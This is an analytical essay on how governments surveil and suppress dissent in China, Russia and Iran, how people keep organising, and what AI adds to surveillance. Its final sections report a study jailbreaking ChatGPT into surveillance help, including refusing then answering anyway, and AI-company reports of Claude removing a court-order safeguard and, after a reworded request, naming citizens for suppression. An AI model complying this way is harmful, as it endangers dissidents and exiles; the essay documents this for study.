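The mass internment drive in Xinjiang ran from 2017 to 2019, and the methods of repression have since changed. *Xinjiang's Repression of Uyghurs Has Evolved, Not Ended*, an article in Foreign Policy, relies mainly on the account of Zhang Yabo, a Han Chinese police officer who worked in Hotan, in the south of the region, until he fled China in late 2023. Zhang estimates that about a quarter of the adults in his village had been in the camps. In early 2023, officials there received quotas for detentions of up to 15 days. They searched the previous decade of residents' lives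 for offences such as missing a flag-raising ceremony or owning dumbbells. They could also punish people who turned down state-assigned work by making them attend daily meetings that lasted until two or three in the morning.

Zhang is one witness from one village, and his account ends in 2023. But according to official reports, work transfers reached a record 3.4 million in 2025, with some people counted more than once. Zhang saw such transfers leave his village with mainly the elderly, the sick and young children. Dispersing the working adults makes it harder for neighbours to organise, even if nobody monitors what they say.

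### Minxin Pei on informers and party organisation

Minxin Pei argues that even in the rest of China, control depends more on people than on AI. Cheung (2024) interviewed him about his book *The Sentinel State* in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*. Pei believes that after the 1989 Tiananmen protests the Communist Party learned to stop challenges before they began, because killing protesters had done it so much damage. It does this with relatively few police because party cells, neighbourhood committees and informers do much of the watching.

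Pei estimates that China has up to 15 million active informers, or about 1% of the population, a share close to the Stasi's. Most of them do not spy on dissidents. Only about 3% of the largest group's reports concern people the state regards as enemies, such as dissidents and members of banned religious groups. The rest cover what is happening in society generally. The police also run their own spies. A police gazette from Shaanxi province suggests that about 10% of these spies infiltrate criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, while 40% watch places such as libraries and stations. The remaining half pass on whatever they hear. Another system divides neighbourhoods into grids of about 1,000 people, each with an attendant who reports problems through an app.

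The state closely watches a much smaller group. Pei estimates that about 1% of the population is on its blacklists, and thinks that an increase to 2% could overwhelm the system. That assumes watching twice as many people takes roughly twice as many watchers, which would be less true if AI did more of the watching. Pei also notes that the system is designed to watch known threats and cannot predict new ones. The blank-paper protests of 2022 caught Beijing by surprise.

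Pei's figures come largely from yearbooks in which local governments summarise their own achievements, so they may exaggerate how active the informers are. They still show that the state invests heavily in human surveillance, though not how well it would work without technology. Pei considers the Chinese system more effective than the Stasi because of its technology. Beraja and colleagues found that police purchases of facial recognition dampened unrest, which also suggests that the technology makes surveillance more effective.

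Pei may underestimate how hard surveillance is to evade. He says that a mask or hat can defeat facial recognition, and that wrapping a phone in foil stops the police from tracking it. In Xinjiang, a phone that disappeared from the network set off an alert, and hiding from one device could bring a visit from an official. Officials and technology thus reinforced each other.

### Health codes against bank depositors in Henan

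China's pandemic health codes gave local officials an unusually simple way to stop people from travelling. Lin and Wang describe the system in *The big data bureau*, drawing on interviews with officials in four cities. A phone app showed each person a green, yellow or red code. The city combined the symptoms people reported with location data from phone companies, and linked these to their identity number, address and workplace. A green code let someone enter public places, and a red one meant 14 days of quarantine at home. The police and the health authorities ran the system together, which would have made it easier to use for purposes other than disease control.

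In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, used COVID-19 health codes to restrict the movement of bank depositors. Several rural banks had frozen withdrawals that April, and customers from around the country planned to go to the city to demand their savings. Many found that their codes had turned red. The city later counted 1,317 affected depositors in its own inquiry and disciplined five officials.

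The depositors could still complain to each other, but the red codes made it much harder for them to gather. Police did not have to stop each traveller because station staff and hotel clerks were already turning away anyone with a red code. But the depositors could easily spot the trick by comparing codes, since everyone with the same grievance had the same supposed infection risk. Public outcry forced the city to back down. In July, hundreds of depositors protested outside the central bank's branch in Zhengzhou, where men in plain clothes beat some of them. The codes had delayed the protest by a few weeks. A less conspicuous measure, such as the alerts about petitioners' train tickets that Xu describes, might have worked for longer.

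### Cameras and messaging apps in Russia

In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of him on the messaging app Telegram. A week later they arrested him in the metro, and a court fined him for holding a solo demonstration without notice. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights concluded that the police had used facial recognition to identify him from the pictures and then to find him. It ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

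Glukhin could not prove that facial recognition had led the police to him. The judges inferred it, partly because Russia neither denied it nor gave another explanation for how officers had found him so quickly. Many protesters arrested days after an event would have the same difficulty, so such cases are hard to count. In 2022 Moscow police also began using the metro's cameras to detain known activists on public holidays, before any protest had begun. The monitoring group OVD-Info recorded dozens of these detentions.

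Glukhin had chosen to protest openly, and facial recognition kept him from staying anonymous in the crowd. The preventive detentions did more to stop people from acting together, since they kept experienced protesters away on days when others might have joined them. Neither use of the cameras let the police hear private conversations. Facial recognition at protests extends beyond countries like Russia, and Privacy International's *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (2026) includes Brazil, Israel and the United Kingdom among its examples of authoritarian use.

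Russia has put pressure on private conversation mainly by trying to move it to Max, a messaging app that the technology company VK launched in 2025 with state support. OSW's *Wielki rosyjski firewall* (2025), a report by a Polish research institute, describes the internet as the last space of freedom in Russia and says the Kremlin is trying to close it. In August 2025 the authorities restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, and from September sellers had to install Max on new phones. By June 2026 Russia had blocked both foreign services, according to Reuters' *Kremlin tightens web controls as Russians rely on VPNs and multiple phones* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026) reports that the main mobile carriers agreed the following month not to charge for data used on Max.

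WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. Max launched without this protection, so its operator could read users' messages and pass them to the security services. CNews' *Мессенджер «Макс» попал под санкции «за шпионаж». VK тоже зацепило* (2026) reports that the European Union sanctioned the company behind Max in July 2026 and described the app as full of surveillance tools. This evidence shows that the authorities could get private messages, but not how often they read them or punish people for them.

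Many Russians still use the blocked services. In October 2026 WhatsApp's audience on Android phones in Russia grew for the first time since the blocking began, and Telegram's was also rising, according to CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026). But a conversation can move to Max if just one person refuses to deal with VPNs. People may also join Max because they have to follow a school or housing group there, and then use it to talk to friends. The state can therefore make the private option inconvenient without banning private talk.

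### Iran's reports from passers-by

Iran has directed much of its surveillance at women who refuse to wear the compulsory headscarf. In April 2023, after months of protests over the death in custody of Mahsa Amini, police announced that they would use cameras to identify them. In March 2025 a United Nations fact-finding mission described an app called Nazer that let police and approved members of the public report a woman seen in a car without a headscarf. Users entered the number plate, place and time, and the system texted a warning to the car's owner. Police could impound the car if it happened again. The mission also reported drones over Tehran and facial recognition at the entrance to a university there.

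As in Zimbabwe, the technology makes informing easier rather than replacing it. Someone who would never have confronted a stranger or gone to a police station can report a woman in a few seconds, and she cannot tell who did it. The family car had been fairly private, but the threat of having it impounded gives a father or husband who owns it a reason to control what his passengers wear. Yet many women in Tehran still went out with their hair uncovered, openly defying the rule and showing other women who saw them that someone else was refusing too.

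In January 2026 the Iranian government cut off almost all internet access in response to nationwide protests. A shutdown makes it harder for protesters to find one another, but it also disrupts ordinary business and leaves the authorities with fewer messages to read. A government confident that it could identify the organisers from their messages would have had less reason to disconnect everyone.

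## How people go on speaking and organising under surveillance

Iran's internet shutdown in January 2026 silenced the government's supporters along with its opponents. China's government is usually more selective. It deletes particular posts and detains particular people, which leaves its critics room to try other methods. In autumn 2022, dissent there grew from one man's banners to street protests in 31 cities in under seven weeks.

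### From a bridge to toilet walls

On 13 October 2022, shortly before a Communist Party congress gave Xi Jinping a third term as leader, Peng Lifa hung two banners from the Sitong Bridge, a busy Beijing overpass. One asked for food instead of COVID tests and votes instead of rulers, and the other called for strikes and for Xi's removal. Police soon took them down. Censors restricted even words like "bridge" and "courage", according to The Standard's *Slogans from rare Beijing protest spread across China*. Weibo users switched to the hashtag "I saw it", which didn't mention Peng or the bridge. Censors removed that too, and some users said they had permanently lost their accounts, Global Voices' *China censors online chatter after anti-Xi Jinping protest* (2022) reports.

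A recent graduate using the name Chen Qiang tried to share the news on WeChat, but the app kept censoring it. In CNN's *Anti-Xi protest spreads in China and worldwide*, he says he wrote Peng's slogan on the door of a public toilet stall instead, terrified of being caught. People in at least seven other cities also put up the slogans, often in toilets, which were among the last public places without security cameras.

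One Instagram account run by anonymous Chinese citizens received only about 20 reports of slogans from mainland China. Another received around three dozen, about half involving toilets, and the two lists may overlap. There were probably more slogans, since China blocks Instagram and many people who saw one would have had no easy way to report it.

A toilet slogan worked like the unsigned letters to gamekeepers that Scott described. Readers learned that at least one person nearby agreed with them, but not who. Jolie, a Chinese student who put up posters in London, was moved to see photographs of similar posters from around the world. She had grown up afraid that classmates might report her, and now wondered, "how can we recognize each other?" The disguised speech had survived censorship and, in Kuran's terms, could raise people's estimates of how many others opposed Xi. But it gave those people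 no way to meet, and they had not yet begun to act together.

### The White Paper protests

On 24 November 2022, a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed at least ten people. Many Chinese blamed lockdown measures for trapping the victims. Two days later, passers-by in Shanghai began laying flowers by the sign for Urumqi Road. NPR's *China's authorities are quietly rounding up people who protested against COVID rules* (2023) reports that pictures of the flowers drew more people, until hundreds had gathered. Someone shouted for Xi Jinping to step down, and dozens joined in. Riot police charged at dawn, but by then videos had reached other cities.

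This looks a lot like what the threshold models describe. Laying flowers for the dead carried little risk, and each person who did it made the street slightly safer for the next. Few of those hundreds would probably have come to a protest against Xi advertised in advance.

The next evening, a journalist called Xiao Han read in a WeChat group that people planned to mourn outside the Urumqi government's office in Beijing. When they heard that police were already there, they went to the Liangma River instead. Her account appears in Wainao's *China's Youthful Idealists*, which uses false names for the protesters. Elsewhere, friends passed on news privately and people set up Telegram groups for their own cities, according to Inquirer's *Dating apps and Telegram*.

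Many in the crowds held up blank sheets of A4 paper, which gave the protests their name. The sheets contained no forbidden words, but everyone understood the meaning, including the police. People by the river also chanted the slogans from Peng's bridge protest, which six weeks of censorship had not erased. Chen Dong, a lawyer who was there, told Wainao that he had felt as if he were living in a black box until he saw how many people thought as he did.

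That weekend, people still talked privately, disguised what they said and acted together. Thousands took part across the country, according to Chinese Human Rights Defenders (2025), a network of activists. Less than two weeks later, the government dropped most of its zero-COVID rules. It had already begun to ease them, and Human Rights Watch's *The Legacy of the White Paper Protests* (2025) credits the protesters with speeding up the end of the policy.

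### How police found the protesters

Police used phones to trace protesters who had hidden their faces. Deccan Herald's *How China's police used phones and faces to track protesters* describes a protester named Zhang, who wore a balaclava and goggles and changed his jacket in some bushes to lose the men he thought were following him. Police called him the next day, told him his phone had been in the area, and knocked on his door 20 minutes later. The article also describes another man, Wang, who had taken off his mask for a while. An officer told him that facial recognition had identified him and that there would be "no second chance". A recorded police call described in Gan and Xiong's *Chinese police are using cellphone data to track down protesters* is firmer evidence than protesters' memories.

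Police in Beijing questioned people whose phones had been near the river and let most of them go within hours, which limited the harm to people flagged by mistake. But police then looked for organisers, though participants said the event had none. They decided that an accountant must be an organiser because she administered a Telegram group about the vigil. Wainao reports that police arrested all the members of one chat group, and that a woman who had not gone to the protest spent 37 days in detention because of a WeChat group she belonged to.

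The formal arrests began on 18 December, three weeks after the protests, when the government had already given up the policy the protesters opposed. Police rearrested people they had already released, among them a young editor who had recorded a video for friends to publish if she disappeared. Ten Beijing protesters stayed in detention until April 2023 and then had to return to their home towns. Courts later sentenced Kamile Wayit, a Uyghur student who had shared a video of the protests, to three years in prison. They sentenced the filmmaker Chen Pinlin to three and a half years for a documentary about the protests.

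Zhang thought that after such visits it would be "very difficult to mobilise people again". Many protesters deleted Telegram or stopped using VPNs, which made it harder to find each other again. Consequence Forum's *The A4 Revolution in China* notes that no nationwide wave has followed. But people kept talking. Cheryl, a lawyer in Chengdu, hosts discussions on subjects from egg freezing to the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Dozens of people come each time, and some stay into the early hours. She told Wainao that bookshops had sprung up since the protests. An informer could attend her discussions, so they are hardly an offstage space in Scott's sense, but they let strangers get to know each other.

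### What encryption protects

*China’s AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) uses one case to show that censorship in China extends to private messages. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality, but it vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague. What people write on WeChat can also send them to prison. In March 2026 a court sentenced the human rights lawyer Xie Yang to five years and cited several of his WeChat posts, according to his former wife, quoted in *China Prominent Rights Lawyer Sentenced to 5 Years* (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

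End-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp and Signal use, would have prevented the censorship of that joke, because the company that carries the message cannot search it for banned words. It also stops a government from reading everyone's conversations at once, so the government has to target particular people and their phones.

*China fights lockdown protests by targeting smartphones* (Yang, 2022) reports that after the White Paper protests, police stopped people at random in cities such as Shanghai to check their phones. Xiao Han was deleting her messages when officers came to her flat and took her to a police station, where they scanned her phone. They found nothing and let her go that night. She thought some of the people still detained had not deleted their messages in time.

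One unlocked phone exposes everyone in its owner's chat groups. If each member has a 5% chance of having their phone searched, the chance that police read the group's messages is about 23% in a group of five friends and about 87% in a group of 40. These figures assume that searches are independent, but police who find one member will look for the others. Encryption therefore protects a few confidants much better than it protects a group large enough to arrange a demonstration.

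An informer in the group can read everything without searching anyone's phone, as the Zimbabwean activists found. Protesters in China worried about this too. Some saw friends' Telegram accounts active while the friends were in custody, and suspected that police were using the accounts (AFP, 2022). If so, the police could read old messages and perhaps write new ones in a trusted person's name. Telegram groups did not have end-to-end encryption in 2022, though news reports often called Telegram an encrypted app.

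Encryption also does little to hide who contacts whom. If five people all message a sixth on the evening before a protest, the sixth looks like an organiser even if nobody can read the messages. In the United States, police can get records of people's calls and movements, often without a warrant, according to The Marshall Project (2024), a news organisation that covers criminal justice.

Such records do not always keep people at home. EFF, an American digital rights group, found that US police agencies had run hundreds of searches of a number-plate database in connection with protests in 2025, including the No Kings demonstrations in June and October, which went ahead. People who expect no punishment for marching have less reason to care whether a camera photographed their car.

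In China, people can be punished just for reaching a foreign messaging app, because this usually requires a VPN. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026) describes two recent cases in Hubei province as part of a trend towards punishing individual VPN users as well as those who provide the service. China Digital Times' *【CDT周报】第292期* (2026) examines tender documents for systems that would link VPN traffic to named people, profile them, decrypt the traffic and preserve evidence. Suppliers may be unable to deliver everything the buyers want, especially the decryption, but a system could identify VPN users without reading anything they send.

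### How coded language works

Many Chinese characters sound the same or nearly the same, so writers can get past a filter that looks for banned characters by using harmless ones that sound similar. When censors blocked discussion of the Henan bank protests in 2022, people wrote about Holland, because its Chinese name, Helan, sounds like Henan. *"Grass Mud Horse" and other homophonic puns threatened with extinction*, on Language Log, reports that the provincial capital then became Amsterdam and the frozen deposits became tulips. Neither of those sounds like the original, so readers had to know the first pun to understand them.

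People also use abbreviations and homophones to get round censorship. During the White Paper protests they wrote "banana peel", which has the same initials in Chinese as Xi Jinping, and "shrimp moss", which sounds like "step down". *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) surveyed social media users, who thought satire, abbreviations and homophones were the best ways round censorship. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2021 Shared Tasks on Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic* (2021) cites a 2015 experiment that gives this view some support, finding that homophones could keep posts on Weibo for longer.

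Coded posts stay up longer, but rarely permanently, because censors learn the codes. During the November 2022 protests against China's zero-Covid policy, censors first blocked the obvious keywords and place names. People responded with mock praise, posting only "good good good" or "right right right". By the Monday after the protests, censors had deleted many of these posts and references to "A4 paper", and users were turning to more elaborate wordplay, according to Oman Observer's *How China is protesting zero-Covid*. Censors also targeted "I just want to see a movie", a phrase people used to complain about lockdowns.

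The authorities have also tried to suppress wordplay in general. In October 2024 China's internet regulator began a campaign against homophones and distorted characters, and encouraged people to report them (Radio Free Asia, *China launches crackdown on ‘unauthorized’ use of language*). Under broad rules, censors also remove innocent posts, such as a question about a type of flask whose name sounds like Xi's (Michigan Public, 2024). When a state-owned news outlet announced the campaign, many commenters replied that they used odd language only because censors had banned so many ordinary words, according to China Digital Times.

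Most coded language in China may have nothing to do with dissent. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, used AI to search the captions of about 200,000 film-summary videos for words partly or wholly replaced by Latin letters. Around 80% of the creators altered words. They mostly disguised terms for violence and crime, and words such as "most" and "first", which Chinese advertising law restricts. Film summaries contain a lot of violence, so creators of other content may alter words less often.

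So many people disguise words for commercial reasons that a political code word may attract less suspicion. But Zhao argues that disguising words also reinforces restrictions, because creators avoid what they believe the platform restricts, whatever its actual rules. Someone who writes "unalive" for "die" is adapting to censorship at least as much as resisting it.

Satire can work without coded language. In April 2026 state security officials blamed "foreign forces" for the popularity of "lying flat". Online commenters ridiculed the claim, and one vlogger said he wanted to report the foreign forces for failing to pay him. Freedom House's *The CCP is Trying—and Failing—to Extinguish Defiance among Chinese Citizens* describes the mockery and says censors have since removed it. Disguising dissent as ordinary content does not protect people if the police are willing to prosecute what they think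 it hides. In Hong Kong in October 2026, police arrested two people over social media pages that reportedly mixed insurance advertising with support for protest, according to Human Rights in China.

### Accounts run from exile

Li Ying, a Chinese man living in Italy, runs an account called "Teacher Li is not your teacher". People in China send him photographs and videos of protests, and he publishes them where Chinese censors cannot delete them. A Beijing protester known as Dan Mu posted nothing herself but sent information to friends abroad, and she believes this is why she escaped arrest.

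Exile accounts let people in one city see what others are doing elsewhere. They also record people who protest alone. China Digital Times lists eight solo protests with banners, placards or projected slogans between February 2023 and October 2025, five of them in 2025. In July 2024 Fang Yirong hung a banner in Hunan that closely followed Peng's. Chai Song, who had slogans projected onto a shopping centre in Jinan, named Peng as his inspiration. Chai inspired Qi Hong, who did the same in Chongqing in August 2025. These individuals could still speak openly without needing to meet, but they lacked the safety and numbers of joint action.

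Chai and Qi are now abroad, but the list does not show that any of the others are safe. Peng has reportedly been sentenced to nine years in prison. Chinese Human Rights Defenders could not confirm the report but considers it credible. Campus security took away a man who protested at Peking University. Mei Shilin, who hung three banners in Chengdu in April 2025, has disappeared.

The exile accounts have limited reach inside China, where most people cannot see them without a VPN. After a solo protest in Beijing in October 2025, censors on Weibo also blocked searches that combined Li's account name with the protest's location. Living abroad does not fully protect the people involved either. Civicus Monitor, which tracks civil liberties, says that China uses spies to infiltrate activist groups overseas. In July 2025 the authorities arrested Tara Zhang Yadi, a student activist based in France,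 when she returned to China.

### Whether people always adapt

Law, an activist and former Hong Kong legislator, is fairly optimistic. "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read," he writes, and every new pun or symbol gives people some time before the censors catch up. He adds that platforms still have to pay human reviewers to check ambiguous posts. Language Log goes further and predicts that the authorities will never cope with their citizens' creativity.

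People have to learn a new code just as censors do. A code that only 50 friends know keeps their messages secret but is useless for reaching strangers, and by the time millions know it, the censors do too. Codes therefore help people organise mainly while they are spreading and censors have not yet caught on, a period that AI able to read coded speech could shorten. In November 2022 a day or two was enough, because people were already angry and the pictures spread overnight.

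Optimists can also point to the increase in protests in China despite some of the most extensive surveillance in the world. Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor, which collects reports of protest from social media and other sources, counted 5,343 events in 2025, 44% more than in 2024, according to a summary of its issue for late 2025.

But we know about all these cases because somebody succeeded. Chen Qiang wrote on the toilet door and later spoke to reporters. A student who thought about writing there and decided against it appears in no article, and there may have been one such student for every slogan, or a thousand. The studies of activists in Zimbabwe and Britain have the same problem. Such cases show that surveillance has not silenced everyone, but we cannot tell from them what share of people it has silenced.

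Success can also go unrecorded, since friends who have criticised the government safely over dinner for ten years don't appear in any data. Censorship also hides protests. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) counted 846 events from April to June, 45% fewer than a year earlier. In February the internet regulator had told platforms to remove content that "incites negative feelings", and Freedom House estimates that posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by half. If the count fell in proportion to the posts, censorship could explain the whole decline, and the true number of protests may not have changed.

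Small private circles may never become organisations, which is a harder objection for the optimists. Homeowners, workers and rural residents were behind most of the protests counted in 2026, and they usually have a local grievance and already know who shares it. Crowds can also form quickly around a single shocking event. In 2025 residents of Jiangyou, in Sichuan province, held large protests over the authorities' handling of a school bullying case, and some chanted "give us back democracy". Freedom House reports that social media posts about it spread faster than censors could delete them. But Civicus Monitor reports that the authorities quickly repress protests and have shut down critical civil society groups. People who try to connect separate grievances are at particular risk. Feng Rui, a citizen journalist, went missing in September 2026, and sources told Human Rights in China that police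 had detained him for compiling a review of the previous year's labour disputes.

One exception is the owners' committee, through which residents organise against the company that manages their building. Freedom House has recorded more protests involving these committees. They are lasting organisations with members and a common interest, though they usually oppose a property manager rather than the party.

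Having no organisation helped the White Paper protesters at first, because police had no organiser to find and could not make the early, targeted arrests that Xu describes. It became a disadvantage in December, when police returned for people one at a time. Friends found lawyers for some of them, but there was no body like Poland's Solidarność to call a strike for them. At least one employer dismissed a journalist after her arrest. When her name came up in a chat group of fellow journalists, someone suggested that not mentioning her might protect her better.

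## What AI systems add to surveillance

To arrest people who had gathered by the Liangma River, Beijing police had to find out whose phones had been there, look through messages, decide who had done what, and send officers to people's homes. Surveillance that ends in punishment usually involves four steps: collecting data, reading it, linking it to a particular person, and acting on it. AI has greatly reduced the work of reading the data. It also helps people write the software that collects data and match anonymous accounts to names, but it helps much less with physically detaining people.

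For years, governments could collect more data than they could read. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls how the US National Security Agency struggled to justify its mass data collection to Congress after the Snowden leaks. It had spent billions of dollars and could show only that the system had helped to catch one donation of $8,500 to al-Shabab, a Somali terror group. Ball, a journalist who reported on the leaks, thinks the agency had more data than it could handle. There may also have been few plots to find, in which case better analysis would not have helped, but a government looking for people who dislike it would find many.

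### The cost of reading one person's messages

Suppose each person in a city of a million sends and receives 5,000 words of messages a day. At 250 words a minute, a human reader would need 20 minutes for each person's messages and could cover 24 people in an eight-hour shift. Reading everyone's messages would take about 42,000 readers working every day of the year.

AI companies usually charge for language models by the token, which is a word or part of a word. In English, 5,000 words a day is roughly 7,000 tokens, or about 2.6 million tokens a year. Prices differ widely between small models and the most capable ones, so the table uses three assumed prices rather than any company's actual rate.

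| Assumed price per million tokens | One person's messages for a year | A city of a million for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.26 | $260,000 |
| $1 | $2.56 | $2.6 million |
| $10 | $25.60 | $26 million |

Even the highest of these figures is a small fraction of what 42,000 readers would cost. But the estimate covers only one quick reading of text. Phone calls need transcribing first, and a joke may make sense only to someone who has followed the conversation for weeks. If the model reread the previous 30 days of messages every day, the cost would be 30 times higher, or about $77 per person per year at $1 per million tokens. A government could avoid most of this added cost by rereading only the messages that looked suspicious the first time.

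These prices exclude the cost of obtaining the messages. A cheap model does not give a government access to encrypted Signal messages or to a conversation in someone's kitchen. Russia's effort to move private conversations onto the state-backed app Max probably exposes them more than a better language model would.

Automated reading doesn't give police more officers either. If a model flagged one person in a thousand each day in the same city, police would have 1,000 people to visit. Sending two officers for two hours each time would take 4,000 hours of work a day, or the full shifts of 500 officers. Some punishments need no visit. A platform can delete an account automatically, and officials in Zhengzhou could turn a health code red from an office, though staff at stations and hotels still had to enforce the red codes.

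### Asking ChatGPT for help with surveillance

Between March and May 2026, Hussain tested how much help with surveillance a member of the public could get from the free version of ChatGPT without logging in (*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, 2026). The 110 requests covered seven areas, including planning camera networks, writing monitoring software, profiling individuals and inferring private facts such as political beliefs. Half stated the task in plain language, and the rest used jailbreaks, which word a request to get round a model's safeguards, such as by presenting it as fiction or academic research.

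ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks, or 73 of 110 in all. The two sets described different tasks, so the difference between 33 and 40 does not measure how much the jailbreaks helped. When Hussain added a short jailbreak to the start of the 22 plain requests that had failed, eight of them succeeded.

Requests that combined several kinds of surveillance succeeded most often, in 11 of 12 cases, and requests about disinformation and censorship least often, in 8 of 18. A plan for a large camera system can look like ordinary engineering, while a request to spread lies about an election is plainly objectionable. One jailbreak, framed as science fiction, produced working code to scan a company's network for talk of unionising and alert the managers.

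ChatGPT sometimes refused a request and then gave the information anyway. In response to one request about suppressing protest, it declined to help identify or suppress dissidents, then described how a surveillance system would identify organisers and map their contacts. Hussain warns that counting refusals can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

One person judged all the answers in the study, though two AI models that rated them separately agreed with those judgements between 84.5% and 95.5% of the time. Hussain wrote and revised the requests by trial and error, so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Hussain also did not compare the answers with what someone could find through a web search. A skilled engineer would probably have managed without ChatGPT, and Hussain expects it to be most useful to less skilled people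 and to states with little technical capacity.

### Surveillance that AI companies have caught

Mali's state intelligence service appears to have gained new surveillance capabilities with the help of AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a consultant, probably based in the capital, Bamako, who used the company's AI model Claude to do most of the engineering for a surveillance platform called Lakana 360. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national phone networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption or VPNs, and infer secret meetings.

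Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records. At the consultant's request, Claude removed this requirement from the part of the platform that uses a language model to write a dossier on any phone number. The phone networks, not AI, still provided the access. But one person with a subscription did work that would ordinarily have needed a team of engineers, any of whom might have objected or disclosed the work.

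Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which stopped the design work. The ban did not stop the platform, because the platform runs on local models that Anthropic does not control. Anthropic does not link the platform to any particular arrest.

Anthropic found two units in Iran linked to paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. It used Claude to help analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit, in the city of Qom, built a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times tool and collected people's identities from social networks. Both units put their findings into a shared system called Arman. Each person's file had a tab marked "action" and held their national ID number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts.

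In several Chinese cases, AI sped up office work. A religious affairs intelligence operation that once needed many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office, which used Claude to help produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhist groups and members of the banned Falun Gong movement. Its dossiers had sections for scandals and for anything the state could use as leverage. Another operation used Claude to turn 15 to 30 or more news articles a day into briefings for officials. One person could read that many articles, so Claude probably saved more time on writing and formatting than on reading.

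AI systems can also help authorities decide what to do about particular people. A user in a group of accounts linked to Chinese police and state security asked Claude for a weekly report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but when the user reworded the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens and sorted them by what the authorities should do, such as intercepting them before they could petition, summoning them for questioning or watching their movements. Accounts in the group also tracked the exile account "Teacher Li" and asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

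OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published similar cases since early 2025. *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes users, probably in China, who were promoting a tool to search social media for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. They claimed in their sales material that the findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain, but OpenAI could not verify this. The users asked ChatGPT to fix the tool's code, but the code relied on a small model from Meta that anyone can download, so OpenAI could not see whether anyone ran the tool.

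OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user's proposal to compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning when "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs were travelling. Chinese police had tracked petitioners in a similar way since the first phase of the Golden Shield Project. Two other users asked who was funding an X account critical of the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not include the answers. Linking a post to a person still requires a record that connects them. OpenAI was still finding requests for help with surveillance in June 2026, and its *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) reports that accounts making political cartoons had also sought help designing social media monitoring systems.

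OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) provides the best evidence of how much human labour is still involved. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish reports on what they called "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. One report claimed 300 operators in a single province, and others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. The operators ran thousands of fake accounts and used Chinese AI models on their own machines. The reports also describe offline work, including the arrest and interrogation of a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet, and explain how officers might make false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord.

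Some of these tactics would make it harder for critics to find one another. The user said operators had created dozens of imitations of the X account of a dissident, Hui Bo, so that people searching for him would find the fakes, and had filed thousands of complaints to get his real account restricted. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints, but in November 2025 the account was restricted and searches brought up imitations. Operators can thus use a platform's own rules to help silence someone whom Chinese police cannot reach.

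*How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) analyses Anthropic's cases from the point of view of people in exile. The three researchers work at the Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital threats to civil society. According to a summary, *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), they think AI has partly replaced the linguists, analysts and programmers whom governments needed to pursue critics abroad. They also note that exiles leave a lot of information in public, which an AI system can assemble into an account of someone's contacts, politics and weaknesses.

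The researchers want AI companies to look for combinations of requests, such as monitoring social media, locating people and inferring their politics, instead of relying on obvious keywords. They also want companies to warn the communities these operations target. Anthropic can ban a user who runs such an operation, but the people targeted may have no Claude account and no other way to learn that they are being watched.

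Pundyk and colleagues also caution that the cases show only what one company could detect over a short period, and do not show that any of the surveillance led to a physical attack. Anthropic chose cases because they were notable or new, so they do not indicate how common such misuse is, and they would not include a careful agency with its own model.

### Reading dialects and coded speech

The planters Scott described could not follow a pidgin, so they made enslaved people speak English. AI removes much of the protection that an unfamiliar language used to give. An operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to recruit informants in Syria. Anthropic attributes the case, with low confidence, to a contractor for Chinese state security. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect, translated replies as they arrived, and checked that the military terms sounded right. The operator also used Claude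 to sort messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, looking for Uyghurs who were short of money, separated from their families or losing faith in their cause.

Following a dialect is easier than recognising irony or a new code, because many people already speak the dialect. The closest documented attempt to infer political views from posts comes from a commercial platform that Anthropic attributes to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a surveillance company. Its operator gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each writer's location, social group and political leanings, with a confidence score for each. Those scores are only the model's own estimates, and Anthropic does not say how often the labels were correct. Hussain asked ChatGPT to help build surveillance tools, not to interpret disguised posts, so that study doesn't show how well AI can interpret them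 either.

Some of the Chinese codes would be harder for a model to detect than others. A model could probably flag a post about frozen deposits in "Holland" because the rest of the post would not fit the Netherlands. The "good good good" posts of November 2022 are harder because they use the same words as sincere praise. A model processing millions of posts could detect that praise had suddenly become far more common on the night of a protest, which would indicate that many people were being sarcastic, but not which ones.

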